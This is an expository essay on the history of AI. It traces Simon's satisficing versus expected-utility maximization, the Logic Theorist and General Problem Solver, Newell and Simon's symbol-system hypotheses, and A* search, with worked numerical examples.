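# From heuristic problem solving to the rational agent in artificial intelligence

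## Satisficing and maximizing as two accounts of rational choice

Artificial intelligence became a field of research in the 1950s, and its early programs solved problems by search. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote two of the best known, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. Both used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search but guarantee neither a solution nor the best one. By the 1990s the field's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, presented AI as the design of rational agents, systems that choose the action they expect to do best on some measure of performance. From about 2000, other writers argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goals, and they usually had a maximizer in mind.

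Much of the difference between heuristic problem solving and the rational agent goes back to an argument in economics about how people choose. Most economists and statisticians favoured the view that a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility. Simon, who came to computing from the study of how organizations make decisions, held that people mostly satisfice, meaning that they search until they find something good enough and then stop.

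### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average. Take each outcome that the act might have, multiply its utility (a number for how strongly the chooser prefers it) by its probability given the act, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o of the act A. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

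The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same, but leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to explain where the sizes come from.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of maximizing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and added a full proof in the 1947 edition. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities. The usual modern statement has four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries. Her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. And if she prefers A to B,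 she also prefers a gamble with A among its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place. When a person's preferences obey these axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

The walker's preferences illustrate the construction. If getting wet has utility 0 and staying dry with free hands has utility 1, the utility of carrying the umbrella is the probability p at which she would be indifferent between carrying it for certain and a gamble that keeps her dry with free hands with probability p and leaves her soaked otherwise. With the original numbers, p is 1/2; with the altered ones, it is (4 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 1/3. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of staying dry with free hands. Because 0.4 is below 1/2 but above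 1/3, she carries the umbrella in the first case and leaves it at home in the second.

The walker doesn't need to do any arithmetic. If her preferences are orderly enough, an observer can describe her *as if* she maximized a sum. The utilities record her preferences, and the theorem doesn't explain how she arrives at them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the axioms, together with Paul Samuelson's method of defining utility through the choices people make, moved economic modelling away from reasoning and towards choice. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the chooser isn't given any probabilities. The theorist derives both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

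Milton Friedman defended the gap between economic theory and the process by which people actually decide. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) quotes his 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions are never realistic and need only be good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, as judged by the theory's predictions. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) remarked that economists of this school "believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice."

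### Simon's model

Simon was interested in the process of choosing. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* listed what the classical rules require of a chooser. She must know the possible outcomes of each option, assign each outcome a value, and rank them all consistently. To maximize expected value, she must also assign the outcomes probabilities. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind.

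In the simplest form of his replacement, the payoff takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The chooser examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. The boundary between the two values is her aspiration level, a term from psychology that Artinger and colleagues trace to German work by Dembo in 1931 and to Lewin's English version of 1935.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this "a vague principle", but he needed it because a fixed level might leave the chooser with no acceptable option or with far too many. Lowering the level after failures eventually makes some option acceptable, and raising it after successes reduces the acceptable options until the choice is nearly unique. The chooser can also respond to failure by looking for new options, and Simon thought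 that more persistent organisms would rely more on widening the search and less on lowering their standards.

The model also drops the von Neumann–Morgenstern requirement that the chooser be able to compare any two options. Someone who weighs two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for the three. Under Simon's rule, she sets a minimum for each and takes a job that meets all three.

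Simon's evidence that such rules save computation came from chess. He estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, would allow about 10²⁴ legal variations from each of two middle-game positions. By looking for a move that led to clearly won positions, rather than for the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions are a small sample and the estimate was rough, as he acknowledged, but the saving is so large that the roughness hardly matters.

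Simon wrote the first draft of this paper as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that grew out of American military planning at the end of the Second World War. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the start of Project RAND to December 1945, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. On 14 May 1948, RAND separated from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. By RAND's own account, its name is a contraction of "research and development" and its first client was the US Air Force. Its early reports covered satellite design and the placing of bomber bases, and its staff built a computer named the JOHNNIAC, after von Neumann.

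The model first circulated at RAND as paper P-365, Simon (1953), *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. This version already had the two-part search, the chess positions, the moving aspiration level and most of the wording of the 1955 article. The ideas came out of discussions in the summer of 1952 with Herbert Bohnert, Norman Dalkey, Gerald Thompson and Robert Wolfson. The RAND version does not explain how a chooser might set her aspiration level rationally, an important gap that Simon promised to fill in a later paper. He did so in an appendix to the 1955 article, after further work with the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute, under an Office of Naval Research contract. The phrase "bounded rationality" is now the usual name for his whole approach to choice with limited time, information and computing power. McSweeney (2010), in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational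 Choice*, dates its first appearance to 1957.

### Selling a house

The appendix concerns an example used throughout both versions of the paper. A man selling his house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. An economist will object that $25,000 is plainly better than $16,000, so a payoff with only two values misdescribes what the man wants. One of Simon's answers was that the man may never face both offers at once. Buyers come one after another, and he must accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next, so he only has to decide whether it is good enough.

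Simon showed that a seller who knows the probability distribution of future offers can set his acceptance price to maximize the expected sale price. On any given day, it should equal the price he can expect if he refuses today and sets his acceptance prices optimally from then on. If he has a deadline, he can work backwards from it. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and he must sell by the third day. On the third day he takes whatever comes, which is worth 50 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything below 50. Half the time he will sell on the second day, at an average of 75, and half the time he will go on to the third day, where he can expect 50. His expected price if he reaches the second day is therefore 62.5, and this is his acceptance price on the first day.

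The calculation is simpler still with no deadline and a cost for each offer. Let offers again be uniform between 0 and 100, and let every offer cost the seller 2 to obtain. Call the lowest price he will accept v. One more offer beats v with probability (100 − v)/100, and when it does, it beats v by (100 − v)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two, and at the best v it just equals the cost:

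(100 − v)² / 200 = 2

This gives (100 − v)² = 400, and v = 80. The optimal rule is to accept the first offer of 80 or more. Such a seller waits for five offers on average, sells at an average of 90, spends 10 on the search and keeps 80. Other rules do worse:

| Rule | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Cost of search | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 60 or more | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
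| Accept 80 or more | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Accept 90 or more | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Start at 95, lower by 5 after each refusal | 5.3 | 86.8 | 10.6 | 76.2 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 80, who has never heard of expected value, refuses every offer below 80 and sells to the first buyer who reaches it. Given the same buyers in the same order, she sells to the same person at the same price as the maximizer, so no one could distinguish the two from records of their sales.

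The table's last row is closer to what Simon expected of people. A seller who does not know the distribution of offers, "satisfied with a more bumbling kind of rationality", starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. If she starts at 95 and lowers her price by 5 after each refusal, she ends up less than 4 short of the optimum. This good result is partly due to 95 being a sensible starting price. If she had started at 40, she would usually have sold to the first or second bidder and kept about 65.

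One can take the match at 80 as proof that satisficing is only maximization with the cost of search included. George Stigler built such a theory of search in 1961, in which the buyer of a second-hand car searches until the cost of looking further equals the return. Simon said in his Nobel lecture that Stigler had poured the idea "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". But Simon had derived the equivalence himself for the house, and he granted that choice with adapting aspiration levels might in the long run coincide with optimal choice once the costs of search were counted.

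Simon objected to how much the maximizer has to know. To arrive at 80, she must know the range of offers, that they are uniformly distributed, and what waiting costs. Simon wrote in 1955 that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of future offers to set the price, and far less to apply it once it is set. A defender of maximizing can reply that the seller might learn the distribution and count the cost of learning it. But then she must know how much the learning is worth before she has done it, which is the same problem one level up. Researchers later met this problem in computers when they studied metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations are worth doing. Simon did not think the two views "antithetical". He accepted that an aspiration level might itself adjust rationally, and asked only that theorists make clear which level of the hierarchy they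 were discussing.

The two sellers behave differently when conditions change. If the cost of an offer rises from 2 to 8, the equation gives v = 60. The maximizer drops to 60 at once and keeps 60 on average. A satisficer who adjusts only to how often good offers turn up still holds out for 80, because the buyers are the same as before. On average she pays 40 for five offers and keeps 50. If she also took account of her search costs, she would eventually lower her price, but only by gradual adjustment. Satisficing is therefore a rival to maximization when it is a claim about the procedure, and an observer can check that claim's consequences.

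The seller's problem also suits the maximizer unusually well. Artinger and colleagues find that later research on satisficing split into two traditions that seldom met. One deals with risk, where the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. There the optimum is the standard, and satisficing typically falls short of it. The other deals with situations in which nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or in which the complete list is too long to work through, as in chess, with its roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. They argue that satisficing can outperform more complex strategies in these situations, including rational choice models, and note that Savage himself had put intractable problems outside the domain of expected utility.

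In practice the choice is often between solving a simplified problem optimally and finding a good enough solution to a more realistic one. Simon had worked on factory scheduling, where a firm must decide how far to let production follow fluctuating orders. The full problem took too much computation to solve, so he and his colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic, which made the best rule linear and easy to calculate. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory and, he said, at best satisfactory for the real one. Management scientists used both approaches, and Simon thought neither was better in general.

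## The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Simon's two chess positions suggested that finding a good enough move takes only a small fraction of the search needed to find the best one. From the autumn of 1955 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw tried the idea out on a computer. Newell and Shaw worked at RAND, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell already knew the rival view from working on game theory with Morgenstern at Princeton before he joined RAND, as Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) relate in *The Research of Allen Newell*. He had also taken a class from George Polya, the mathematician whose *How to Solve It* (1945) brought the word "heuristic" back into use.

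### Working backwards from the theorem

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and the ways of joining them. Here ~p means "not p", p ∨ q means "p or q", p · q means "p and q", and p ⊃ q means "p implies q". The theorems it tried to prove came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon (1956) specified the program in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND paper of July 1956, and Shaw later got it running on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer.

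A proof is a list of expressions, each of which is an axiom, a known theorem or a consequence of earlier lines. Someone who starts from the axioms and writes down whatever follows can go on forever without meeting the theorem she wants. The Logic Theorist started from the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe its four methods in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. The program tried them in a fixed order:

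- Substitution: look for a known expression that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables. Success here completes the proof.
- Detachment: to prove B, look for a known expression A ⊃ B, and take A as the new problem.
- Forward chaining: to prove a ⊃ c, look for a known a ⊃ b, and take b ⊃ c as the new problem.
- Backward chaining: to prove a ⊃ c, look for a known b ⊃ c, and take a ⊃ b as the new problem.

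The program could also swap a connective for its definition, since *Principia* defines p ⊃ q as ~p ∨ q. The last three methods replaced one problem with another. The program kept a list of these subproblems, applied the same four methods to each, and did not retry any that had failed.

Newell and colleagues illustrate this with p ⊃ p, when the program already has the axiom (p ∨ p) ⊃ p and the theorem p ⊃ (p ∨ p). Substitution fails because no stored expression is similar enough to the target. Detachment finds p ⊃ (q ∨ p). Replacing q with ~p gives p ⊃ (~p ∨ p), which by definition is p ⊃ (p ⊃ p). So p ⊃ p would follow if the program could prove p, but p stands for any statement and has no proof. Forward chaining then uses the stored theorem p ⊃ (p ∨ p), which leaves (p ∨ p) ⊃ p to prove. Since this is already an axiom, the proof is complete.

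The Logic Theorist reduced its work mainly by choosing which stored expressions to look at. Before trying a substitution, it made a crude description of the target by counting the levels, distinct variables and variable places on each side. It then tried only the stored expressions with the same description, about one in ten. This similarity test is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it can make the program skip a useful theorem.

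Newell and colleagues compared these results with the main exhaustive method they could devise, which they estimated would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. According to *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's survey of the theory as it stood in 1970, the number of possibilities to examine by brute force was 10 raised to a power in the hundreds or thousands, while the program typically searched a tree of about 50 branches for its harder proofs. The two estimates do not agree, because the JOHNNIAC carried out about 15,000 operations a second, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ in a thousand years, far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰. The exhaustive search is hopeless by either estimate, so the discrepancy does little to weaken the argument.

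A more important weakness is that the Logic Theorist was compared with exhaustive generation of proofs, which is a poor systematic method for propositional logic. Much better ones exist. An eight-line truth table settles whether an expression with three variables is a theorem. The logician Hao Wang used a systematic method in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), and his program proved over 200 of the *Principia* theorems in a few minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon could answer that they wanted to learn how a person with limited means finds a proof, and people do not work like Wang's program. That is a fair answer for a theory of human thinking, but it leaves open whether heuristics are the best way to get a machine to prove theorems.

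### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

In the first experiment, Newell and colleagues loaded the axioms and gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in the book's order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. The time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step in the proof.

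The program failed to prove the other 14 theorems. A run could end without a proof because it ran out of time, storage, or subproblems to try. The JOHNNIAC's fast memory had 4,096 words, and every failed line of search added expressions to store. Running time rose so steeply with proof length that the program could fail on a theorem merely because its proof was a step or two longer than the others.

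The published accounts differ on which earlier theorems the program could use, and this affects the score. In their 1958 paper, the three men wrote that the program stored each theorem it had proved for use in later proofs. Their earlier conference paper, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), says that they gave it all the earlier theorems, whether or not it had proved them. If so, failing to prove one theorem could not cause the program to fail on a later one, and the score of 38 measures how it did on each theorem when given all the preceding theorems in the book.

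The experimenters also varied what the program had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12, p ⊃ ~~p, in one step in about ten seconds. When they cleared everything except the axioms from memory, it failed. When they restored one theorem, 2.03, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes.

The first proof was short because Theorem 2.11 of *Principia* is p ∨ ~p. Substituting ~p for p gives ~p ∨ ~~p, which by definition is p ⊃ ~~p. The program failed to prove this from the axioms alone, although they allow a three-step proof by its own methods. The axiom (p ∨ q) ⊃ (q ∨ p) has (~~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ (~p ∨ ~~p) as an instance, and its right-hand side is the target, so detachment leaves ~~p ∨ ~p to prove. By definition that is ~p ⊃ ~p, which chaining and substitution prove exactly as they proved p ⊃ p. Either the program's similarity test screened out the axiom or the program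 stopped searching too soon. In both cases, the rules of thumb that made the search feasible also kept it from finding this short proof.

Extra knowledge could also slow the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many unproductive paths, but only about 15 minutes with just the axioms and Theorem 2.16.

Newell, Shaw and Simon were pleased that the Logic Theorist resembled a student, who also does better on a graded series of exercises and can profit from a hint. By 1970 Simon and Newell called the evidence that the program worked in the same way as people "slender". They still claimed that it demonstrated sufficiency, because a system that could only read, write, store, erase and compare patterns had done something that requires thought in people. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the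 First Artificial Intelligence Program* credits the team with showing that the program could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician. That overstates the result, since the program failed on 14 exercises of this kind, although, by the same account, its proof of Theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one in *Principia Mathematica*.

### Objects, operators and differences

The Logic Theorist's methods were particular to logic. The team's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the search method from the facts about the task. Newell and Simon (1958), again with Shaw, described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December 1958. RAND issued the report as paper P-1584 in February 1959, according to the file list at Bitsavers, an archive of old computer documents. In O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter of a programming book, Peter Norvig called the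 idea of one program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it, "grandiose".

The description has four parts. Objects are the states of the problem, such as expressions in logic or arrangements of a puzzle. Operators change one object into another, and each applies only to objects that meet its conditions. Differences are the ways two objects can fail to match, ranked by how hard they are to remove. A table connects each difference to the operators that may reduce it.

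The main example came from experiments in which O. K. Moore and Scarvia Anderson asked people to turn one logical expression into another with a given set of rules. Newell and Simon used twelve rules. Part of the table for them looks like this:

| Difference | Rules that may reduce it |
|---|---|
| The terms stand in the wrong order | A ∨ B → B ∨ A, and the same for A · B; A ⊃ B → ~B ⊃ ~A |
| The connective is wrong | A ∨ B ↔ ~(~A · ~B); A ⊃ B ↔ ~A ∨ B; A · (B ∨ C) ↔ (A · B) ∨ (A · C) |
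| The terms are grouped wrongly | A ∨ (B ∨ C) ↔ (A ∨ B) ∨ C; A · (B ∨ C) ↔ (A · B) ∨ (A · C) |
| There is a term too many | A · B → A |

GPS uses means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then applies an operation that reduces it. The program works on three types of goal. To *transform* A into B, it compares the two. If they match, it has finished. If they differ, it sets the goal of reducing the difference, and then the goal of transforming the result into B. To *reduce* a difference, it finds an operator in the table and sets the goal of applying it. To *apply* an operator to A, it checks the operator's conditions. If A meets them, it produces the new object. If not, it treats the mismatch as a difference to reduce, then tries the operator again. In the diagram in *G.P.S* (Rapaport, 2001), transform and apply goals each lead to a reduce goal and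 to another goal of their own type, so the program can nest subgoals to any depth.

Newell and Simon's example asks the program to turn R · (~P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R.

1. The goal is to transform the first expression into the second. The program compares them and finds that R is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a difference of order.
2. For order the table offers the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The expression meets the rule's condition, and the program produces (~P ⊃ Q) · R.
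3. The new goal is to transform this into (Q ∨ P) · R. The right-hand sides agree. On the left, one expression has ⊃ and the other has ∨, a difference of connective.
4. The first rule that the table offers for connectives is A ∨ B ↔ ~(~A · ~B). To use it on ~P ⊃ Q, the program would first have to change ⊃ into ∨. That is the very difference it is trying to remove, so it rejects the subgoal as no easier than the one it started from.
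5. The next rule is A ⊃ B ↔ ~A ∨ B. With ~P for A and Q for B it gives ~~P ∨ Q. The two negations cancel, and the whole expression is now (P ∨ Q) · R.
6. The left-hand side still differs from the goal in order. The swapping rule for "or" turns P ∨ Q into Q ∨ P.
7. The program compares (Q ∨ P) · R with the goal, finds no difference and stops.

Step 4 prevents an endless loop. Without such a test, the program would set a subgoal of changing a connective in order to apply a rule that changes connectives, then set the same subgoal again, and never return. The rule that a subgoal must be easier than its parent is another heuristic. It keeps the search short but sometimes excludes a solution that requires a harder subgoal first.

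### Students who think aloud

Newell and Simon wanted GPS to solve problems by the same steps as a person. To find those steps, they asked subjects to think aloud while solving problems, and compared the transcripts, which psychologists call protocols, with the program's printed record of its goals. They did not ask subjects to explain how their minds worked. Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued in 1958 that thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and that it differs from theorizing about one's own thoughts.

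In *GPS, A Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon compared a student's protocol with the program's trace on a harder problem, which was to turn (R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q · P). The student first thought of dropping one half of the expression with the rule A · B → A, but saw that this would lose either P or Q, and he needed both. GPS tried the same rule on each half and rejected the results for the same reason. Both then tried to apply the distributive rule, which requires an "or" in each half, so they used A ⊃ B ↔ ~A ∨ B to replace each ⊃. This gave (~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q), where the distributive rule still fails because one R is negated and the other is not.

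GPS's steps matched the student's only loosely in places. The student changed both halves at once, while GPS changed them one after the other. The student then said he should have changed only the left half and went back to do so. GPS had no equivalent of this correction.

The step that the student and GPS both rejected is the beginning of a solution. With the two halves kept as separate lines, R ⊃ ~P gives P ⊃ ~R, and together with ~R ⊃ Q this gives P ⊃ Q, from which the target follows in three more moves. GPS compared each line with the goal separately, found a letter missing and abandoned the step. This is good evidence that the program had something in common with the student. A shared error is stronger evidence than a shared success, because any method that solves a problem must reach the same answer.

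The comparison is limited evidence because it concerns one person on one problem, and the program was hardly independent of the data. Newell and Simon explained in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that many of GPS's basic mechanisms came from careful study of such protocols. Matching the behaviour of new subjects is a stronger test than matching the kind of transcript the designers worked from. Another reason for caution is that Simon and Newell's 1970 survey concluded that behaviour on such problems reveals only a few broad features of the human system: it works on one thing at a time, its short-term memory holds a few symbols, and it takes 5 or 10 seconds to store a new one permanently. Within those limits, they thought, the task has the most influence on what people do.

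### Eleven tasks, and the limits of generality

GPS was named for the hope that one program would serve for many tasks. In their book *GPS*, George Ernst and Newell (1969) tested this by applying the program to eleven tasks: missionaries and cannibals, symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi, proving theorems in the predicate calculus, a father and his sons crossing a river, a monkey trying to get bananas, a three-coin puzzle, parsing sentences, the bridges of Königsberg, measuring water with jugs, and completing letter series. Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that the Königsberg walk is impossible, so the program could not solve that problem.

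The Tower of Hanoi shows how much GPS gained from a good description of the problem. Three disks of different sizes sit on one peg, and the solver must move them to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If the differences are ranked by size, with a misplaced large disk as the most serious, GPS first sets out to move the large disk to the third peg. The operator's conditions fail because the other two disks are in the way, so GPS sets out to move the middle disk to the second peg, and for that it must first put the small disk on the third. Continuing in this way gives the shortest solution, seven moves, with no wrong turns. If the smallest disk ranks first instead, GPS puts it on the third peg at once and must then move it off again before the others can go there. GPS's success on the puzzle therefore depends almost entirely on the ranking, which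 a person supplied.

No simple ranking worked for some other tasks. In the best-known version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. On the sixth, one missionary and one cannibal must return, reducing the number of people on the far bank from four to two. If the difference is measured by the number of people still to cross, this necessary move increases it, so means-ends analysis gives poor guidance where guidance matters most.

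A table of differences could not keep the search manageable on longer problems. Suppose there are ten legal moves at each step and the table cuts these to three worth trying. A ten-step solution then lies among 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, lines of search instead of ten billion. At a thousand operations a line, a machine with the JOHNNIAC's speed would search them all in a little over an hour. A twenty-step solution lies among 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines, and the same machine would need more than seven years. A heuristic that removes a fixed share of the moves lowers the base of the exponential but not the exponent. To do better, the solver needs enough knowledge of the domain to go almost straight to the answer, and GPS was designed to keep such knowledge out of its method.

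Newell later called methods of this sort "weak". They apply almost anywhere because they require little information about the task, but for the same reason they give little help. Someone also had to choose the objects, write the operators and decide which differences counted before the program could start, so the method suited what *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* calls "well-defined" problems, such as proofs in logic or geometry. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), after these early programs he turned to the inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind, and in his last decade to a new system called Soar.

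### A test that a state passes or fails

The two programs chose much as Simon's satisficer does when the payoff has only two values. In the Logic Theorist an expression was either proved or not, and in GPS the current object either matched the goal or still differed from it. Both programs stopped at the first success. The Logic Theorist's three-step proof of Theorem 2.12 counted as much as its one-step proof, because nothing in the program ranked shorter proofs above longer ones.

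Neither program used probabilities or utilities. GPS did rank differences by difficulty, working on the harder ones first and rejecting subgoals that were no easier than their parent goals. But this ranking only guided the search and assigned no value to the result.

When Simon's chooser fails to find a good enough option, she can lower her aspiration level or look for new options. The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver only looked for new options, because part of a proof would not do. Each subproblem or subgoal gave them another place to look, until they ran out of time, storage or things to try. This half of Simon's model suits problems in which an answer is simply right or wrong.

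An economist could still describe the Logic Theorist as a maximizer. If finding any proof has a utility of 1 and finding none has a utility of 0, stopping at the first proof is optimal. This description is correct but adds nothing, because when all proofs are equally good, any proof that is good enough is also the best. The description becomes useful when some solutions are better than others, as when a robot must find a short route rather than just any route, or when computing time matters. If each minute of computing cost money, an ideal prover would compare that cost with the chance that the next subproblem leads to a proof. The Logic Theorist had no estimate of that chance, and its makers, rather than the program, decided when it should give up.

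### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, on 20 October 1975, and their lecture appeared in print in March 1976. In it they drew two general hypotheses from twenty years of such programs. They compared these hypotheses to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short qualitative statements that a science can build on and that evidence could overturn.

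The first is the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds expressions made of symbols, which are physical patterns, and has processes to create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can carry out as a computer runs a stored program. The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficient means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to be intelligent. Necessary means that anything intelligent, people included, will turn out to be a physical symbol system.

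Newell and Simon cited the programs as evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, and the success of symbol models in psychology as evidence that they are necessary. They added that no rival theory had been specified in enough detail to compete. This last argument was the weakest, since it depended on which theories psychologists had thought of by 1975. Neural networks trained on data now perform many of the tasks for which Newell and Simon expected people to write symbol structures. Whether that counts against the physical symbol system hypothesis depends on how loosely one defines "symbol".

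The heuristic search hypothesis adds that such systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until they produce a solution. To state a problem is to give a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and to solve it is to generate a candidate that passes the test. Newell and Simon used chess to show that an easy test does not guarantee a good generator. Checkmate is easy to recognize, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

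They argued that problem solvers need heuristics because their time is limited and they must choose what to examine. A system that could search every branch of a growing tree, taking the same time for each new level, would not need rules of thumb, but they set such systems aside because no real person or computer works that way. Simon had given the same reason in 1955 for replacing the decision maker who maximizes with a more modest one.

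In the lecture, Newell and Simon also measured the intelligence of a system by "its ability to achieve stated ends" when the environment varies and creates difficulties. This is close to the rational agent of later textbooks, except that an end here is something a system either achieves or fails to achieve. In their remarks on chess, though, they allowed that a player must rate each line of play by approximate, often mistaken measures of how likely it is to lead to a win. These measures have degrees, but Newell and Simon used them to guide the search and kept checkmate as the test of success.

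## Optimal search and the first utility-based robots

The General Problem Solver stopped at the first solution it found. That makes sense for proofs, but a driver going to another city would rather not take a road twice as long as necessary. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), at the Stanford Research Institute, showed in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* how a program could use rough knowledge of a problem to shorten the search and still be certain of finding the best solution. They set out to combine two traditions. Mathematicians had algorithms that always found the best path through a network, but cared less about computation time. Heuristic programmers used special knowledge to reduce computation, but generally could not guarantee the best path. The resulting algorithm, A*, is also part of the early history of robotics. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest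 for Artificial Intelligence*, places it in his chapter on mobile robots, under the institute's robot Shakey.

### A* and the cheapest path

A* works on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links with costs. In the example that Hart and his colleagues used, the nodes are cities and the costs are road distances. To expand a city is to list the cities that its roads lead to. A* decides which city to expand next by computing, for each city n that it has reached but not yet expanded,

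f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining distance from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the length of the whole trip through n. A* always expands the city with the lowest f, and it stops only when that city is the goal.

Suppose that roads lead from the start S to three towns: K at a distance of 2, L at 5 and M at 3. A road of 9 runs from K to the goal G, and one of 4 from L to G. From M the only road on goes to N, a distance of 3, and from N it is another 10 to G. The three routes therefore have lengths of 11, 9 and 16, but the program discovers the roads only as it expands the towns. It does have a map, from which it can measure the straight-line distance from any town to G. After it expands S, it has these figures:

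| Town | g, distance from S | h, straight line to G | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| L | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| M | 3 | 9 | 12 |

K has the lowest f, so A* expands it and finds a route to G of length 11. A program that accepted the first solution would stop here. A* continues because L has an f of 9, so there may be a shorter route through L. Expanding L gives a route of length 9, so G now has the lowest f and the search ends. A* never expands M, because even a straight road from M to G would make the whole route 12 long.

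The guarantee depends on h never being larger than the true remaining distance. Suppose A* were about to stop at the goal with a route longer than the shortest one. Some town on the shortest route would still be waiting for expansion, and A* would already have found the best way to reach it, because the start lies on that route and A* has followed it up to some point. For that town, g is exact and h is at most the true remaining distance, so f is at most the length of the shortest route. This is lower than the goal's f, so A* would have expanded the town first. A* could otherwise fail only by searching forever, which Hart and his colleagues ruled out by requiring every link to have at least some fixed positive length.

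An overestimate can break the guarantee. If the program estimated the distance from L to G as 7 instead of 4, L would have an f of 12, and A* would accept the route of length 11 through K.

Hart and his colleagues called an algorithm admissible if it always finds a lowest-cost path. Textbooks now also call an estimate admissible if it never exceeds the true cost. An estimate of zero for every town is admissible but gives the search no guidance. With it, A* expands five towns in this example (S, K, M, L and N) instead of three.

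They also proved that, apart from ties, any other admissible algorithm with no better information must expand every town that A* expands. An algorithm that skipped L, for instance, could not rule out a short road from L to G, and would return the wrong route on a map that had one. The proof assumes that the estimates are consistent, meaning that h never falls by more than the length of the road between two towns. Straight-line distances meet this condition.

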